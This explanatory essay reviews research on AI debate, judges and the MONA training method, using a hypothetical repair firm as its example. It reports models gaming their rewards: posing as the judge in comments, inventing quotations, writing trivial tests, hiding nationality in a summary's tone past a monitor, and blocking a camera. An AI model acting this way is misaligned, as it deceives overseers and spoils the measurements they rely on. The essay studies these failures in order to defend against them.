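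After the peak, accuracy without a critic fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't want. The model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and it did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks didn't become dominant and accuracy stayed close to its peak. That stability would be valuable to a firm without an answer key, because the firm couldn't tell when to stop training.

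The critic found its own ways to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The critic was also instructed to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but by late in training it rarely conceded.

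When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but it made no difference with the normal judge.

Two smaller experiments are relevant to debates over plans. In one, the judge saw two solutions without any critique and chose between them, much as the firm's judge chooses between two repairs. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that assessed one solution at a time. In the other, Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did, perhaps because an AI judge has the same weaknesses on every question. A trick that wins debates about software would then probably win debates about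 vans too, but the firm could discover the trick from whichever plans it carried out.

### Teaching the critic the truth, or the judge

Kenton and colleagues also used the true answers to train the critic, with the proposer's model frozen. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it was too reluctant to change its mind, but they didn't establish the cause.

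This somewhat supports using results to train the judge. A model can learn from the truth when it is rewarded for its own assessment, but it learns much less when its reward depends on persuading a judge who may ignore a good argument. However, the two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the critic had a correct answer for every solution, while the firm has only late, noisy results for the plans it chose.

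Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with a concurrent study by Wells and co-authors, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. There too, the proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Wells and co-authors used easier problems, most of which their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Together, the studies suggest that training on verdicts can improve proposals even when the critic is dishonest, but that the judge's verdicts can't be counted on to stay reliable.

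Every problem in both studies has an answer key, so neither study tests choices among actions. Neither study retrains the judge on outcomes, so this way of correcting the judge remains untested.

### Picking a winner by a fixed rule

A judge that can be swayed by length or bold type might do better by following a fixed rule. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies rules that a judge announces in advance and applies to arguments it can check. Its results are theorems, not experiments with AI systems.

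In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know all 40 past rises, but each wants a particular answer. One can cite 32 cases and the other only 8, and the politician doesn't know which is which. The politician has time to check four cases from each. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the citations alone who has more evidence. But the economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets of four, and the other from only 70. Even an irrelevant rule, such as preferring countries with seven-letter names, therefore favours the economist with more evidence.

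If the economists don't know each other's cases, the politician can publish a random ranking of every set that either economist might submit. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins, so each economist simply submits the best one available. If the side that should win has w possible submissions and the other side has l, the wrong side wins with probability

l / (w + l)

Here that is 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

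The politician can do even better if the economists know each other's cases. The rule marks a random 0.45% of the sets each side could submit, and a marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, a coin toss fixes the winner in advance. On average, the economist with 8 cases has 0.3 marked sets and the one with 32 has 162. Even if the weaker side can submit a marked set, about half of the stronger side's marked sets beat it, and the stronger side knows which ones. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

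In this second case, the error can fall faster than one over any power of w/l as w/l grows. No rule can guarantee such a fast decline when debaters don't know each other's evidence. Heckett and Conitzer construct cases in which every rule errs with probability at least l/(2w).

The firm could use the random ranking to compare test reports. Suppose 12 reports support the better repair and 8 support the worse one. If each debater submits one report, the worse repair wins 40% of the time. If each submits a set of four, the worse repair wins 12% of the time, because the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of reports.

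These rules assume that the judge can check the evidence and that a debater who submits something false loses immediately. The judge must also stick to the announced rule even when the arguments support a different verdict. Finding a good rule can also be hard. In the minimum-wage example, a complete rule is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

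The biggest problem for the firm is that the error is small only if the better plan has many more arguments available. Much of the evidence about repairs comes from repairs the firm has already done, so a type of repair that judges have always favoured may have dozens of cases supporting it, while one they have always rejected has none. The rule would then reliably pick the familiar repair. Counting reports also ignores their importance, so a report that plan B wipes order records would count no more than one that it saves fuel.

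### How quickly correction has to work

If the judge can be fooled, the damage depends on how long the firm takes to correct it and how much harm each wrong verdict does. Buhl and colleagues analyse a similar question in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It has four main claims:

- Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
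- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues continually use further debates to correct the debaters, rather than using outcomes to correct the judge, but the same reasoning about delay applies. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions between retrainings. Correction is good enough only if ρk is small compared with the total at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions then grows at most in proportion to ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time.

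Suppose the firm starts one repair a day, and its debaters discover a new trick just after the judge's quarterly retraining. The first affected result arrives 90 days later, too late to make much difference to the next retraining. The firm therefore makes about 180 decisions before it corrects the judge. If the trick lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points each time, it causes about 18 extra failures. The firm can tolerate those failures in ordinary repairs, but not if one of the 180 plans wipes its order records.

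More frequent retraining doesn't help if the training signal is wrong. For a signal that is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, Buhl and colleagues add a second loss, proportional to ρε′T, which grows with every decision. They expect random mistakes by human judges to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones, such as a bias that a debater can exploit. They suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields like mathematics, but warn that the results may not hold for other questions. The day-90 results give the firm a more direct check, because they come from the decisions it cares about.

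For the errors that remain, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst and ask how many bad actions a disaster would take. Suppose 1% of verdicts are wrong, independently of each other. In 180 decisions, there is an 84% chance of at least one wrong verdict, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten or more. Later correction can therefore protect the firm from a disaster that takes ten wrong verdicts, but not from one that takes only one. This protection fails if debaters can coordinate their errors, so Buhl and colleagues would reset the AI system's data centre after each task to make coordination harder.

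They acknowledge that the argument fails when a few mistakes can do great harm. One of their suggestions is to check proposed actions before anyone carries them out. In their example, an AI researcher's papers must pass several debates before anyone uses them. The firm could require the same for any plan that involves its order records. But if the judge misses a danger for a systematic reason, it will probably miss that danger in every debate.

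### The case for approval without results

A further argument for keeping results out of the debaters' reward is that AI systems can learn to corrupt the measurement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer rates each action by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to. Training then favours the action a that maximises

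immediate reward for a + overseer's approval of a

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards from all later steps, so a system can learn to take a first step whose only benefit is making a later step easier to fake. With this method, known as MONA, the first step earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't seen.

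In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances, and a monitor didn't catch it. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

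In the third, a simple agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and score twice, but training with MONA did not.

The firm could face the same problem if a repair began by replacing the software that records faults. A debater rewarded according to the outcome would gain from proposing this repair, because the firm would record fewer faults. If the reward depends on the judge's verdict instead, the debater gains only if the judge approves of replacing the software.

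The protection weakens when approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment but based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The model learned to cheat again by passing nationality to the copy through its tone. The researchers also warn about getting the approval rating from a prediction market, because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to reward the trick without understanding it.

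Retraining the firm's judge on results carries a similar risk. A judge that learns to predict the firm's records will learn that replacing the fault-recording software leads to excellent records. It will then approve such plans, and debaters will learn to propose them, even though no debater's reward depends on the result of its own plan.

Approval also has drawbacks. MONA does nothing to discourage one-step tricks, such as a misleading argument that wins a single debate. It also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it.

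Training with an overseer that is hard to cheat may still fail to teach the agent the task. In the published results for the camera task, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time after MONA training with a perfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn which actions to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have closed much of the gap.

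### What happens if the judge never sees results

A reader commenting on *MONA*, a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, imagines training an AI agent by holding a debate over each of its actions, with a judge who never sees the consequences. The reader asks whether the agent would just learn to take actions that look good to the judge but achieve nothing.

One commenter replies that the overseer can usually correct small mistakes at the next step. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link while the agent is booking a restaurant, they will see the wrong page and approve going back. The commenter also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which seems safe and would prevent many simple errors. Another commenter argues that it is easier to deceive a person about the outcome of a task that took weeks than about a single step.

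These replies work for mistakes that show up quickly. For example, the firm's judge could safely see whether a repair installed correctly, but that wouldn't reveal that the repair tends to fail after two months. If the judge never learns the day-90 results, it can overrate such repairs indefinitely. The debaters have no reason to correct it, since a debater who wins by exploiting the mistake gets the full reward.

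The firm therefore needs the results, but it can choose which ones to use for retraining without further checks. When a plan does much worse than the judge predicted, the judge has probably missed something, and the case can go straight into the training data. When a type of plan does much better than predicted, either the judge underrated a good plan or the plan interfered with the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't always tell which. The firm's engineers can at least compare the fault records with something the plan couldn't have changed, such as customers' own records of when their parcels arrived. The firm shouldn't simply discard the surprising successes, though, or the judge will become too cautious.
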